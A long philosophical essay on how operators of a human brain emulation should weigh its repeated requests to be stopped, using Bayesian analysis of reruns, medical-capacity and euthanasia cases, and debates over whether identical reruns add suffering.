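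Her wish to die was highly repeatable, but acting on it would have been absurd when the doctors could turn off the current. Still, by her own account she really was suffering. If the doctors couldn't have turned the current off, her wish to escape would have been much harder to dismiss.

### From "it recurs" to "it should be honoured"

Someone who takes nine requests in ten reruns as a reason to stop the emulation is relying on an argument like this:

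1. The request has a high recurrence rate.
2. A request with a high recurrence rate has a lasting cause in the emulation.
3. The lasting cause is a considered wish to stop.
4. The operators should carry out a considered wish to stop.

Ten reruns are reasonable evidence of a high rate, at least for this snapshot and these conditions.

A high rate of stop requests across reruns is weaker evidence of a lasting cause than it seems. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish random errors in a test score, such as those from a headache on the day, from systematic errors, which come from something stable, such as a personality trait. Repeating a test averages out only the random errors. A headache normally causes random error because the person probably won't have it at the next test. But if the emulation had a headache when the snapshot was taken at 4:52, every rerun from that snapshot would start with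 it, so the error would be systematic even if the headache would have gone by six o'clock.

Getting the same request from several reruns differs from the repetition that doctors look for in a patient. The Belgian euthanasia act, as quoted by the Belgian Constitutional Court (2015), requires a request to be "voluntary, well-considered and repeated". A patient who repeats a request has had time to reconsider it, unlike ten instances that each ask once. To get comparable evidence, the operators would have to let one instance continue and see whether it still wanted to stop the next day, which might mean another day of suffering.

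The request may have a lasting cause other than a considered wish. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause the results to vary. By that standard, the recurrence rate measures a considered wish only if the emulation has a settled view about stopping and the rate depends on that view. A fault that acted like the electrode would produce the request whatever the emulation's view was. A leading or misunderstood question might do the same if the operators repeated it in every rerun.

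Whether the operators should carry out a considered wish depends partly on what the emulation knows about the alternatives. The Belgian act also requires suffering that nobody can alleviate. An emulation might ask for deletion only because it doesn't know that the operators can pause it or relieve its pain.

If the argument fails, that doesn't necessarily give the operators a reason to refuse. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) stress in *The ability to value* that when doctors judge that a patient lacks the capacity to make a medical decision, it doesn't follow that they should force treatment, because the right course depends on the patient's interests. Similarly, an emulation might be too confused to have a considered wish but still be in agony, which would be reason enough to pause it.

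### Nine requests and three explanations

The operators can calculate how much the ten reruns should change their minds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start by giving a probability of 0.4 to a considered wish, 0.4 to a lasting fault and 0.2 to a brief, accidental disturbance after the snapshot. They expect the request to recur in 90 percent of reruns if a considered wish or a lasting fault caused it, but in only 20 percent if a disturbance did.

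Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after the reruns:

new probability = (prior × chance of the result) / (sum of prior × chance over all the explanations)

| Explanation | Prior | Recurrence rate | Chance of nine requests in ten | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered wish | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.50 |
| Lasting fault | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.50 |
| Passing disturbance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.000003 |

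The reruns nearly rule out a passing disturbance as the cause of the request. They don't change the odds between a considered wish and a lasting fault, which were even at the start. Ninety requests in a hundred reruns would also leave those odds even, because both explanations predict the same results.

The two explanations tie only because both were given the same recurrence rate. If the operators expected a lasting fault to produce the request in 99 percent of reruns, seeing it in nine out of ten reruns would favour the considered wish by about four to one, while seeing it in all ten would favour the fault by more than two to one. The operators would be unwise to rely on one missing request in this way, since nobody can know the recurrence rate of a fault they haven't identified.

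The passing disturbance is easy to rule out only because it happens after the snapshot in the example. A low mood that began before the snapshot, as the headache did, could produce the request in nine reruns out of ten, and it would be neither a fault nor a considered wish.

### When a repair ends the request

Suppose the operators now find a fault and repair it in ten forks, and only one of the ten asks to stop. They also tried a sham repair, which made no difference. They might conclude that the fault caused the request and that the request was therefore not genuine.

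The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because a request can come from both a fault and a considered wish. If a fault caused constant burning pain, the emulation might have weighed its situation well and decided it didn't want to go on like that. Repairing the fault would remove the pain, and with it the reason for asking.

The operators could divide the considered wish in two to allow for the possibility that the emulation wants to escape suffering caused by a fault. They could give this wish a prior of 0.2 and a wish unrelated to any fault a prior of 0.2. The "lasting fault" then covers only faults that produce the request without giving the emulation a good reason for it. Suppose that after a repair, the request still recurs at a rate of 0.9 if it comes from the unrelated wish, but at a rate of only 0.1 if it comes from the wish to escape suffering or from a lasting fault.

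| Explanation | At the start | After nine requests in ten reruns | After one request in ten repaired forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish unrelated to a fault | 0.2 | 0.25 | Almost 0 |
| Wish to escape suffering from a fault | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Fault without a good reason to stop | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Passing disturbance | 0.2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The repair shows that a fault was involved, but there is still a one in three chance that the emulation had a good reason to ask. The relative odds of the two remaining explanations are the same as the operators assumed at the start, so they have learned nothing from the repair about which is right.

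Doctors have seen a repair of this kind work in a person. In *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation*, Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues (2009) report on a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator controlled his movements very well, but who developed a major depression after surgery that resisted treatment. When the doctors switched the stimulation to a different electrode contact, the depression disappeared abruptly and completely. That is good evidence that stimulation at the original contact caused the depression, but it doesn't show whether the man was wrong, while depressed, about how bad his life was.

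Medical ethicists have argued about a similar inference in anorexia. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, review the idea of "pathological values", which come from a disorder rather than from the person. A patient may, for example, value thinness above almost everything else, but that value is likely to change if the anorexia subsides. Some ethicists conclude that it was never really the patient's own. If operators treated stop requests the same way, they would have to dismiss every request that pain relief could end, including the most understandable ones.

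Harcarik and colleagues discuss a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Some people feel that a healthy limb isn't part of them and want a surgeon to amputate it. This feeling is pathological and causes constant distress. The patient in the example compares living with the distress to living without the limb, and prefers to lose the limb. Harcarik and colleagues see no reason to judge that the patient can't make the decision. Presumably a cure for the disorder would end the wish to amputate, but that wouldn't show that the patient had reasoned badly.

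A disorder can give someone a reason to want to die, damage their ability to weigh reasons, or do both, and curing it would remove the request in every case. Euthanasia rules reflect both roles. The Belgian criteria reproduced in *The impact of the euthanasia assessment procedure* require psychological suffering to result from a serious and incurable condition, so the disorder is part of what justifies the request. The Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees state that a request isn't voluntary if it arises from a disorder that affects the patient's mental capacity.

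If the repair works, the operators can offer it to the paused original, which may settle what to do. But if the repair would erase many of the emulation's memories, or if the emulation refused it, they would still need to know whether the request to stop was reasonable.

A repair might also end the emulation's requests without making it feel better. In *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, Simmons and Dashtipour (2015) gave a depression questionnaire to a 54-year-old man whose electrode could make him suddenly tearful. He scored 15 out of 39 before the stimulation, 19 during it and 6 afterwards. They had expected a much larger rise, given how distressed he looked, and suspected that he couldn't express how bad he felt, perhaps because he had trouble concentrating. A repaired emulation that stopped asking might have the same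 difficulty, so the operators should also watch its face, voice and behaviour.

### Reasons, corrections and a repaired memory

The operators will learn more from asking the emulation why it wants to stop than from counting ten more requests. When Simmons and Dashtipour's patient first began to cry, he couldn't explain why he was upset, and he still couldn't after the stimulation ended. If an emulation asks for deletion but can't give a reason, its operators should suspect a fault.

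Giving reasons doesn't rule out a fault, though. The woman in Schildkrout's account said that everything was useless and she felt worthless. These sound like reasons, but they were very general, and she would not have given them a minute earlier. A request is more convincing if it rests on particular facts that the operators can check, such as a pain in the left hand that began at two o'clock or the loss of most memories of a marriage.

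The operators can then see how the emulation responds to correction. Harcarik and colleagues recount the case of Ms G, who refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. The bioethicist Jodi Halpern used her case to argue that a strong emotion can fix a belief so firmly that evidence no longer affects it. Suppose an emulation wants to stop because it believes its pain will never end. The operators could tell it about a virtual painkiller and let it try the drug. If it then wants to continue, the request depended on a false belief. If it still wants to stop and explains that the pain was never the main problem, the request looks more considered. If it reports that the pain has gone but keeps insisting that it will never end, something is wrong with its reasoning.

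An emulation may also have good reason not to believe its operators, because they control everything it sees and hears and it cannot independently check what they tell it. A person in that position might sensibly ignore a promise that things will improve. Letting the emulation feel the relief, or talk to somebody it trusted before the scan, is therefore a fairer test than reassurance.

Comparing the request with the person's earlier values is less informative than it seems. Hermann and colleagues note that values can change over time, sometimes radically, especially near the end of life. Waking up as an emulation is at least as drastic a change as nearing death. Someone who always said that life was sacred might change their view after it without anything having gone wrong.

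Harcarik and colleagues propose two conditions for judging that a patient can't make a decision because of a problem with how they use their values. The impairment must be substantial and traceable to a dysfunction of the brain or mind. The second condition is meant to stop doctors from declaring people incompetent merely for having unusual values. It would offer an early emulation little protection, because operators who looked hard enough could almost always find something wrong with the scan or the model. Operators should have to show that a particular fault interferes with the emulation's ability to weigh its reasons.

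A repaired fork that remembers the afternoon may provide the most useful evidence. To make one, the operators could copy the paused original just after its request and repair that copy instead of the 4:52 snapshot. They could then ask it whether the request had made sense. The woman in Schildkrout's account remembered the entire episode, as did Simmons and Dashtipour's patient. The repaired emulation might reply that it had no idea why it said those things, or that the pain was unbearable and, if no repair had been possible, it would still want the operators to have stopped it.

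Suppose the emulation would defend the request 80 percent of the time if the fault had given it a good reason, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. One defense would then raise the probability of a good reason from one in three to two in three. Nine more forks would add less evidence than the first, since they would all share the same memories and repair.

The operators should wait before they ask. Schildkrout reports that the woman was mildly euphoric for about five minutes after her depression lifted, and Simmons and Dashtipour's patient scored as less depressed after the stimulation than before it. An emulation in that state might understate how bad its experience had been.

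Experts who assess living patients still disagree. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a systematic review, found that clinicians reported adequate decision-making capacity in 95 percent of cases but did not detail how they had assessed it. Others had previously rejected 42 percent of these cases. An assessor of emulations would have more ways to test a request than those clinicians had, but no experience of which answers to trust.

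### When half the reruns include the request

The probability of each explanation depends heavily on which others the operators include. If the emulation asks to stop in only five of ten reruns, they may be inclined to treat the request as a coin toss and ignore it. With the original three explanations, Bayes' rule would give a passing disturbance a probability of 82 percent, but none of the three predicts a recurrence rate near one half. The operators could add a fourth explanation, a close decision, with a recurrence rate of 0.5 and a prior of only 5 percent, scaling down the other priors to make room. The close decision would then have a probability of 67 percent, and the passing disturbance would fall to 27 percent.

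A decision can be serious even when it is close enough that a rerun might change it. Someone with two good job offers might accept either one if they could make the decision again, and then stay in that job for twenty years. Similarly, an emulation that finds life barely worth living, or barely not worth living, might ask to stop in some reruns and not in others.

For medical decisions, ethicists worry more about people who can't stick to a choice. Hermann and colleagues describe a cancer patient who constantly switches between wanting treatment that might prolong his life and wanting palliative care. Harcarik and colleagues describe a patient with schizophrenia who agreed to a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist talked to him, but repeatedly refused over two days when a younger doctor tried to take him to the operating room. They consider his ability to reason with his values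 impaired because his decision changed with his mood and never lasted long enough for anyone to carry it out.

Fifteen-minute reruns can't distinguish an emulation that makes a close decision and sticks to it from one that changes its mind every hour. To tell them apart, the operators would have to resume the original and ask it again later in the evening, and perhaps again the next morning. This requires no new instances, but it prolongs whatever the original is going through.

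They can also look at the five reruns without a request. If those instances talked about stopping and gave reasons for carrying on, the decision was probably close. If the subject never came up, the request rate may reflect the course of the conversation more than the emulation's wishes.

In either case, the original did ask. The five instances that didn't ask have no more authority over its wishes than the five that did, and they can't withdraw the request on its behalf. A doctor wouldn't tell a patient that her request doesn't count because she might not have made it after a better night's sleep. The doctor might still want to wait before doing anything irreversible, and the operators can also wait by keeping the original paused.

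### Rerunning until the answer suits

Operators who want an emulation to continue can nearly always produce an instance that doesn't ask to stop. If the recurrence rate is 0.9, the chance of getting at least one in n reruns is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If an emulation asks to stop in 90 percent of reruns, the chance that at least one rerun does not include the request is 65 percent for ten reruns and 90 percent for 22. The operators could then present the instance that didn't ask as evidence that the emulation is content, or keep that instance running and delete the others. Operators who want permission to delete the emulation could use the same method. If it asks to stop in only 10 percent of reruns, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of 22 reruns will include the request.

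Operators can make a stop request look less stable than it is without intending to deceive anyone. They might discard one rerun because the sound was distorted, try a kinder interviewer, and then decide that the room had been too dark. Each change could be sensible. But suppose they try ten changes, with ten reruns for each, and the chance of the request recurring in any rerun stays at 0.9 throughout. There is a 52 percent chance that at least one set of ten will contain seven or fewer requests. If they reported only that set, a useless change would appear to have helped.

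In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham makes four emulations from scans of his own brain, and each ends itself within fifteen minutes of waking, by its own sense of time. He reruns them hundreds of times with altered surroundings, looking for a distraction that would keep them from wanting to leave, but none works. If he made 300 reruns, and an emulation would choose to stay in just 1 percent of them, he would have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. He therefore has very strong evidence that these copies want to stop soon after waking, and he responds by removing the fifth copy's ability to end itself.

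The fifth copy also illustrates why a high recurrence rate is a poor guide to later wishes. It tries to end itself almost at once and finds that it can't. After a shower, breakfast and a walk in simulated sunshine, it no longer knows whether it wants to leave. Reruns of the first fifteen minutes could not have shown this change. Egan's story isn't evidence of how a real emulation would feel, and Durham had no right to force the experiment on the copy.

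The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable image of a human brain. Users have learned that the emulation cooperates best when they tell it that the year is 2033, soon after its scan. Much later dates make it sceptical or alarmed. An operator who tried different dates until the stop request disappeared would get the same kind of cooperation, which would show only that the emulation is willing to continue while mistaken about its situation.

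The operators can avoid this problem by writing down the number of reruns, the conditions and the decision rule before starting, and then reporting every run. For example, they might commit to ten reruns from 4:52 and treat the request as persistent if it appears in at least seven. If the true rate of requests were 0.9, they would reach the right conclusion almost 99 percent of the time. If it were 0.2, they would wrongly call the request persistent less than once in a thousand tests. One or two instances that didn't ask would no longer change the outcome. The operators could instead use a sequential test with limits fixed beforehand.

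The report has to include reruns that crashed, that the operators stopped early, or in which the emulation refused to talk. The computer could automatically record each restoration of a snapshot and send the record to someone outside the laboratory, so nobody could secretly make a few trial reruns before writing the plan. The plan should also state what the operators will do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing whatever happened, they have no reason to create the instances.

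A plan fixed in advance can still be a bad one. The operators could commit to a leading question or a heavily sedated emulation and then report every run honestly. They might also discover something halfway through that they should have tested, such as an unexpected pain. They could reasonably change the conditions then, but they would have to report the change and check the new finding in fresh reruns, which means running more instances. If an instance is in obvious agony, they should pause it even if the plan calls for another ten minutes.

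A test plan cannot make the operators accept the result. Durham had already ignored four copies and hundreds of reruns, and a written decision rule would have restrained him only if someone else could have enforced it.

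## Whether a rerun adds suffering

If Durham made 300 reruns of up to fifteen minutes each, his copies lived through up to 75 subject-hours, most of it presumably in distress. This total assumes that every rerun adds new experience, which some philosophers deny when the runs are exactly alike. If they are right, operators could repeat an emulation's worst hour in identical runs any number of times without adding suffering.

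### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considered two atom-for-atom identical brains in the same conscious state. On the view he called Duplication, there are two separate experiences that feel the same. On the view he called Unification, there is only one experience, and the second brain is a redundant support for it. He set aside whether there would be one person or two, since one person might conceivably have two identical pains at once.

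Bostrom defended Duplication mainly by pointing to the consequences of rejecting it. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. Under Unification, the copy would add no pain, so avoiding further pain would be no reason to refrain. Bostrom found it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of their brain state existed elsewhere.

Copies of the emulated brain's state may well exist elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought likely, chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, the view that identical brain states produce only one experience, every possible pain would then exist whatever we did, and nobody could cause or prevent one.

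He also thought Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Physicists measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few unlucky observers will measure 3.1 degrees, and we trust our own reading because far more observers get the correct one. But if identical experiences merge, each possible experience exists only once, so wrong readings are as common as right ones.

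The last consequence is that your own brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it begins a sequence of states that some distant brain has already been through.

### What a defender of Unification can reply

The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find in print favoured Unification. Zuboff (1990) imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same stimulation. A researcher swaps a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other and continues until the brains have changed places. If you were one of them, you would never seem to cross the table, yet you would end up on the far side, so perhaps you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answered that there were two lumps of brain matter throughout, each with its own experience, regardless of whose experiences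 they were. The swap may raise a puzzle about personal identity, but it doesn't show that there was only one experience.

In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, Tappenden (2017) gives a fuller defence. He imagines an observer called Hydra, whose body is the whole set of identical bodies in identical, widely separated universes. When all the bodies utter the same sentence, Hydra makes one statement. The bodies must share the same structure but need no contact. If each body opens a box, and some boxes hold a duck and others a rabbit, Hydra splits into one person who sees a duck and another who sees a rabbit.

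No brain has priority, so at 10:34 your brain and the distant one support the same experience together, and Hydra's mind doesn't flicker on and off as Bostrom feared. Tappenden can also answer the argument about evidence. He treats the share of bodies that get each outcome as the probability of that outcome, so Hydra should expect a reading of 2.7 if nearly all her bodies are about to get one. A defender might extend this to ethics and say that our actions change the share of bodies in pain, even if they can't change which pains exist. But if that share matters morally, even an exact replay might make things worse, because it adds one more brain in pain.

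A defender of Unification can also reply to the case of copying a brain in pain. Any real copy would soon have different thoughts from the original, and then there would be two sufferers under Unification as well. Our horror at making the copy may come from expecting this. An infinite universe is a problem for Duplication too, because if it already contains infinitely many instances of a pain, one more doesn't increase the total.

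Duplication also has a problem with counting minds. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* starts from functionalism, roughly the view that a system has a mind if its states affect one another in the right pattern. If each part of one system is paired with its twin in an identical system, the pairs change in that same pattern, so they seem to make up a third mind. If any group of identical systems can be combined this way, fourteen identical runs side by side would contain 16,383 minds. A defender of Duplication could reply that the combined system is not a separate mind because none of its parts can respond independently of the systems it combines.

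Bostrom uses a similar test to decide when one mind becomes two. He imagines splitting every wire of a computer that runs a conscious program. Drawing an imaginary plane along each wire changes nothing, but he argues that inserting insulation there creates two computers, because the halves of each wire could then carry different signals, even if they never do. Moving the computers apart makes no further difference. He accepts that leaky insulation or unreliable parts could produce a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind, although the experience would feel no fainter.

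Engineers in an ordinary laboratory might run the emulation on two machines in step to catch memory errors as they happen. Under Duplication, the eight-hour day would then contain 16 subject-hours, even without any reruns.

### Kent on repeated lives

Even if a repeat is a separate experience, it may not matter as much as the first. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that we can scan the brain of Alice, who is 21 and dying, and emulate the rest of her life. We can run exactly the same life many times, or run the lives of many different people once each. All the lives are equally good, and no emulation knows about the others or affects the outside world. If the value of lives adds up, the two choices are equally good, and repeating Alice is probably cheaper.

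Kent describes two intuitions against counting a repeated life as much as a new one. According to replication inferiority, repeating one person's life is worth less than running the lives of different people. According to replication futility, repeating it is worth no more than running it once. Kent finds it hard to shake the feeling that creating a billion copies of one person would be less good than creating a billion different people. Kent would also feel little extra gratitude for a promise that a bonus year of life would be repeated exactly in other emulations.

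Replication futility doesn't require unification, though unification would support it. Someone could agree that Alice's second run is a separate experience and still think it adds no value. Kent also sees no compelling reason to treat runs in sequence differently from simultaneous ones. This matters for testing because operators would replay an afternoon the emulation had already lived. It may be harder to believe that two experiences hours apart are one, but Kent points out that we understand the flow of time even less than consciousness.

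Kent finds a similar leaning in the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined dividing into two people. Dividing would double the years he had left to live, but he judged it only about as good as ordinary survival.

Kent then argues that repeats don't have to be exact. Suppose that once or twice in Alice's second life, part of what she sees is briefly a slightly different shade. If an exact repeat adds nothing, this life can hardly add much. In symbols, let V be the value of a set of lives and L′ a life almost identical to L:

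if V(L, L) = V(L), then V(L, L′) ≈ V(L)

Without a rule like this, a machine told to create as many valuable lives as possible might run the same life over and over with trivial changes. Kent admits that nobody has a good measure of how similar two lives are, or of how quickly their combined value should rise as they become less alike.

### Whether the reasoning carries over to suffering

Kent assumes throughout that the lives are worth living. One reason to prefer a billion different people is that they make a more interesting universe, but that is no reason to want more varied suffering. Kent also suggests that giving Alice many lives and other people none may be unfair. Fairness would also count against repeating one person's suffering, since thirteen bad half-hours for one person seem worse than one each for thirteen people.

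The idea that all the repeats are literally one experience carries over easily to reruns. The forum post *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* asks us to imagine God watching the worst ten minutes of someone's life, then rewinding the universe to watch them again, and asks whether this has harmed the person. *What if exact copies don't matter but future experiences still do?* proposes that indistinguishable moments happen to the same subject, who feels them only once and notices no difference. But failing to notice a difference proves little, because two strangers with matching headaches still have two headaches even though neither notices the other's pain.

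Wei Dai tests these intuitions with a thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. A hundred identical copies of our world are running on computers, and the organisation that maintains them is short of money. It can either keep one copy for certain or take a 1 percent chance of keeping all hundred and otherwise lose them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, but Dai would choose to keep one for certain and guesses that most people would agree.

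People might prefer one certain copy to a 1 percent chance of a hundred because they think extra copies add little, or because they dislike risk. We can separate these motives by supposing that everyone in the copies is in constant agony. Someone who dislikes risk should still prefer the certain copy, to avoid any chance of a hundred agonies. Someone who thinks extra copies add little should now take the gamble, which offers a 99 percent chance of no agony. If you prefer the certain copy in both cases, you were probably responding to risk.

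Bramble's view in *Passé Pains* is the closest thing to replication futility for suffering. Bramble argues that a pain that exactly repeats one the person has felt before adds nothing in itself to how badly their life goes, and that the harm lies in having had that kind of pain at all. This would explain why regular blood donors stop minding the needle, and why seasoned travellers can read through turbulence that still feels unpleasant.

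It also implies that a thousand years of the same agony would be no worse in itself than the first bout, which is very hard to believe. Bramble replies that we probably fail to imagine a pure repeat, because continued suffering normally brings new pains such as despair or boredom. An emulation in an exact replay wouldn't remember the earlier run, so the repetition wouldn't cause it despair, but it also couldn't recognise the pain as familiar and stop minding it, as the blood donors do. Bramble's argument is also about pains within one life. If each instance has its own life from the snapshot onwards, the pain that follows is new to that life.

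The argument that duplicate suffering doesn't count applies much more widely if near-duplicates count as duplicates. *On building Omelas for shrimp* uses an estimate of 10,000 meaningfully distinct shrimp minds and a million possible environments, which allows 10 billion distinct shrimp lives. On a theory that values only distinct lives, most shrimp would be duplicates whose suffering doesn't count. Their brains are surely not identical atom for atom, so this conclusion depends on how much difference the theory ignores. Kent warns that people could misuse such measures of difference to dehumanise groups they dislike.

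### Calculating a pain and loading it from a disk

A rerun calculates the emulation's states again, whereas a snapshot only stores one of them. A forum post titled *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* tests how much this difference matters, using five scenarios about a man called John Smith:

- A: Someone scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body as though the torture never happened.
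- B: They simulate the scanned brain under torture for ten seconds, over and over again.
- C: They save every step of that simulation and then load the steps into memory one after another.
- D: They do the same with encrypted steps, after losing the key.
- E: They encrypt the steps with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so that without the key the bytes could stand for anything.

The poster is sure that A is wrong and that E is harmless, because E amounts to writing random digits into memory. But each scenario after the first looks like only a small technical change from the one before.

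Several replies place the important change between B and C. In B, the computer calculates each state from the previous one. In C, it only copies the states from a disk, so any torture happened when the computer first calculated them. If someone altered one state in B, everything after it would change too, while in C the next state would load as before. Bostrom's test for separate minds also depends on what the parts would do if something were different.

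One commenter raised the objection that, if this difference matters, two machines could go through exactly the same states and have different experiences merely because one contained extra code that never ran. That result is uncomfortable, but if the sequence of states were enough by itself, loading the recording would be torture, and it would be hard to explain why the encrypted versions weren't.

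If the replies are right, the 64 snapshots on the laboratory's disk don't suffer, and the operators can inspect them freely. An exact replay is closer to B. The operators may already know how it will end, but the computer still calculates every step. A complete recording of the original run would make such a replay unnecessary, but it would be enormous. Under the post's assumptions of 120 trillion synapses, one byte for each and a thousand steps per second, the recording would grow by 120 petabytes per second. The last 7.5 minutes before the request would take 54 exabytes, or 54 billion billion bytes.

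The replies don't settle whether repeating B is worse than doing it once. One commenter was confident that every calculation would give John the experience, and leaned towards adding the experiences up, but admitted to conflicting intuitions.

### Deleting a copy that has a backup

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests a way to judge the deletion of emulations without deciding what they experience. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He thinks deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder because it deprives society of something irreplaceable, but if other copies exist, deletion "seems at worst like property damage".

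Biological people might always have the stronger protection. Aaronson explores the conjecture that nobody can make such a backup of a living brain, even with perfect technology. Quantum mechanics rules out exactly copying an unknown quantum state, and a brain may amplify microscopic states until they affect what a person does. He is sceptical of the larger theory behind this and regards it as an open scientific question. If the conjecture is true, his rule would give a backed-up emulation less protection than a person, whereas Sandberg proposes treating the two alike.

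Under this rule, operators could delete almost any instance they created for a test. They could recreate an exact replay from its snapshot. A varied rerun has new thoughts, but they could usually recreate those too by replaying it exactly.

Aaronson's rule doesn't help operators decide whether to start the instance, because a rerun that spends half an hour in agony destroys no knowledge and can leave every backup intact. Aaronson considers it an advantage that the rule never mentions first-person experience, but this also means that operators can't use it to count suffering. The rule doesn't settle whether ending an instance wrongs that instance in some other way, either.

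### The cost of thirteen reruns

Suppose the operators choose the test with a fixed 13 reruns, which can distinguish a recurrence rate of 0.9 from one of 0.5. The reruns take 6.5 subject-hours in total if they start from the 4:30 snapshot, half an hour before the request, and 104 if they start from nine in the morning. Under Duplication, every repeat counts in full, so all of those hours matter morally.

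Subject-hours measure time rather than suffering. If the emulation was content until two o'clock and miserable afterwards, the reruns from nine o'clock would contain about 39 hours of misery and 65 hours of contentment. The operators may not know when the misery began, so it would be safer to treat all of the hours as possible suffering.

Under Unification, thirteen exact replays might add no suffering, but only varied reruns can test whether the request is stable. Once the emulation's experience in a rerun differs from the original's, it counts separately even under Unification.

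*Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) suggests that slightly different brains can share one mind until the difference in experience becomes noticeable, consciously or not. It imagines three identical people in otherwise identical rooms, who see a dark, a medium and a light grey. They could barely tell dark from light, and could not tell medium from either. The brain seeing medium grey would then belong to two minds at once, which the paper admits is odd.

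In the rat cortex model, the voltages in two reruns diverged within tens of milliseconds, but nobody knows how soon an emulation's experiences would differ between reruns. If it took a whole minute, Unification would imply that 13 minutes of the 6.5 hours added no suffering.

Kent's argument about near-identical lives might imply that a rerun adds little suffering if the emulation sits in the same room with the same pain and only thinks slightly different thoughts. However, Kent's examples are minor glitches with no later consequences, or lasting changes as small as a different shade of red. Reruns could differ much more. One instance might panic and beg for deletion, while another remembers a joke and feels better for ten minutes.

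Kent (2023) argues in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* that small differences have further effects. If a person and their copy do identical experiments, and one sees a 0 while the other sees a 1, their moods and later behaviour will probably differ subtly. Kent concludes that there are now two people. But two people can have very similar afternoons, so this doesn't show that any suffering in the second afternoon counts in full.

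The discount also depends on which similarities matter. If what the emulation thinks matters, reruns may become distinct within minutes. If only how the pain feels matters, a fault that causes constant pain could keep all thirteen reruns alike to the end. The operators would then discount suffering most heavily when it was most persistent, which seems perverse and is a good reason to distrust the discount.

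An invented formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that t hours after the snapshot, a moment in a rerun has this moral weight:

weight = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

The weight starts at zero, when the rerun is identical to the original, and rises towards one as they diverge. A larger τ means they take longer to differ in ways that matter. With a τ of two hours, the average weight is about 0.12 over a half-hour rerun and 0.75 over an eight-hour one. For replication inferiority, we instead assume that the weight starts at one half and rises towards one at the same pace.

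| View | 13 exact replays from 4:30 | 13 varied reruns from 4:30 | 13 varied reruns from 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication, every hour in full | 6.5 | 6.5 | 104 |
| Unification, experiences differ after a minute | 0 | 6.3 | 103.8 |
| Replication inferiority, τ = 2 hours | 3.3 | 3.6 | 91.2 |
| Replication futility, τ = 2 hours | 0 | 0.7 | 78.5 |

The choice between Duplication and Unification makes a large difference only to exact replays. For varied reruns, the lowest figure, 0.7, comes from combining replication futility with slow divergence. It depends heavily on τ, and would rise to 4.4 if τ were ten minutes instead of two hours. The formula compares each rerun only with the original, so allowing for similarities among the reruns would lower the figures in the bottom two rows somewhat.

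Reruns from nine in the morning add a lot of distress on every row. For the shorter reruns, operators who can't decide between the views should plan on the full 6.5 hours. If that figure is too high, they might run fewer tests than they could have justified, but if they use 0.7 and it is too low, somebody may live through hours of distress they didn't count.

### Erasing a rerun afterwards

The operators could delete each instance and all its records, so that nothing of the rerun remained. Similarly, in John Smith's first scenario, he ends up exactly as if nobody had tortured him. The poster assumes that the torture was still wrong. Bramble makes the related point that if you stop minding an old pain, that can't make it true that the pain was never bad for you.

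Duplication and Unification are both ways of counting the experiences that occur, and deleting a file later doesn't change which ones occurred. Someone who accepts replication futility may think an exact replay added nothing, but would think so whether or not the operators erased it. Aaronson's rule might even give the operators a reason to keep the instance, if it had thoughts they couldn't recreate.

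Erasing a rerun would undo its harm only if pain were bad solely for its later effects, such as nightmares or dread of the next test. Preventing those effects is worthwhile, but it doesn't help the instance during its half-hour of pain. A surgeon wouldn't withhold an anaesthetic because a drug could make the patient forget the operation. The paused original never remembers a rerun, whether or not the rerun is erased, so its calm when it resumes is no evidence that the test was harmless.

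## Consent, limits and ways to avoid new instances

When the emulation asked to stop at five o'clock, it may have meant only the instance that had lived through that day, or it may have meant that nobody should ever run it again from any snapshot. Unlike a patient who refuses further treatment, an emulation has to specify which it means, because even one rerun would violate the request if it covered every snapshot.

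### What the request covers

Before pausing the original, the operators could tell it that they have snapshots from earlier in the day and ask whether it objects to their running them. This is the simplest way to find out. It would take a minute or two, which is a long time for someone in agony but much shorter than most reruns. It would be better still to explain snapshots when the emulation first wakes, so that it can later distinguish between requests that call for very different responses, such as "pause me", "delete me but keep this morning's copy" and "delete everything".

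If the emulation said only "please stop", its reasons are the best clue to what it meant. Suppose it asked because of a burning pain that began with the scan. An instance restored from the 4:52 snapshot will feel the same pain, so the reason for stopping the original also applies to the rerun. If the operators told the original that they had granted its request and then started another instance in the same condition, they would be evading the request. It would be similar for a surgeon to drug a patient until she forgot refusing an operation and then ask her again.

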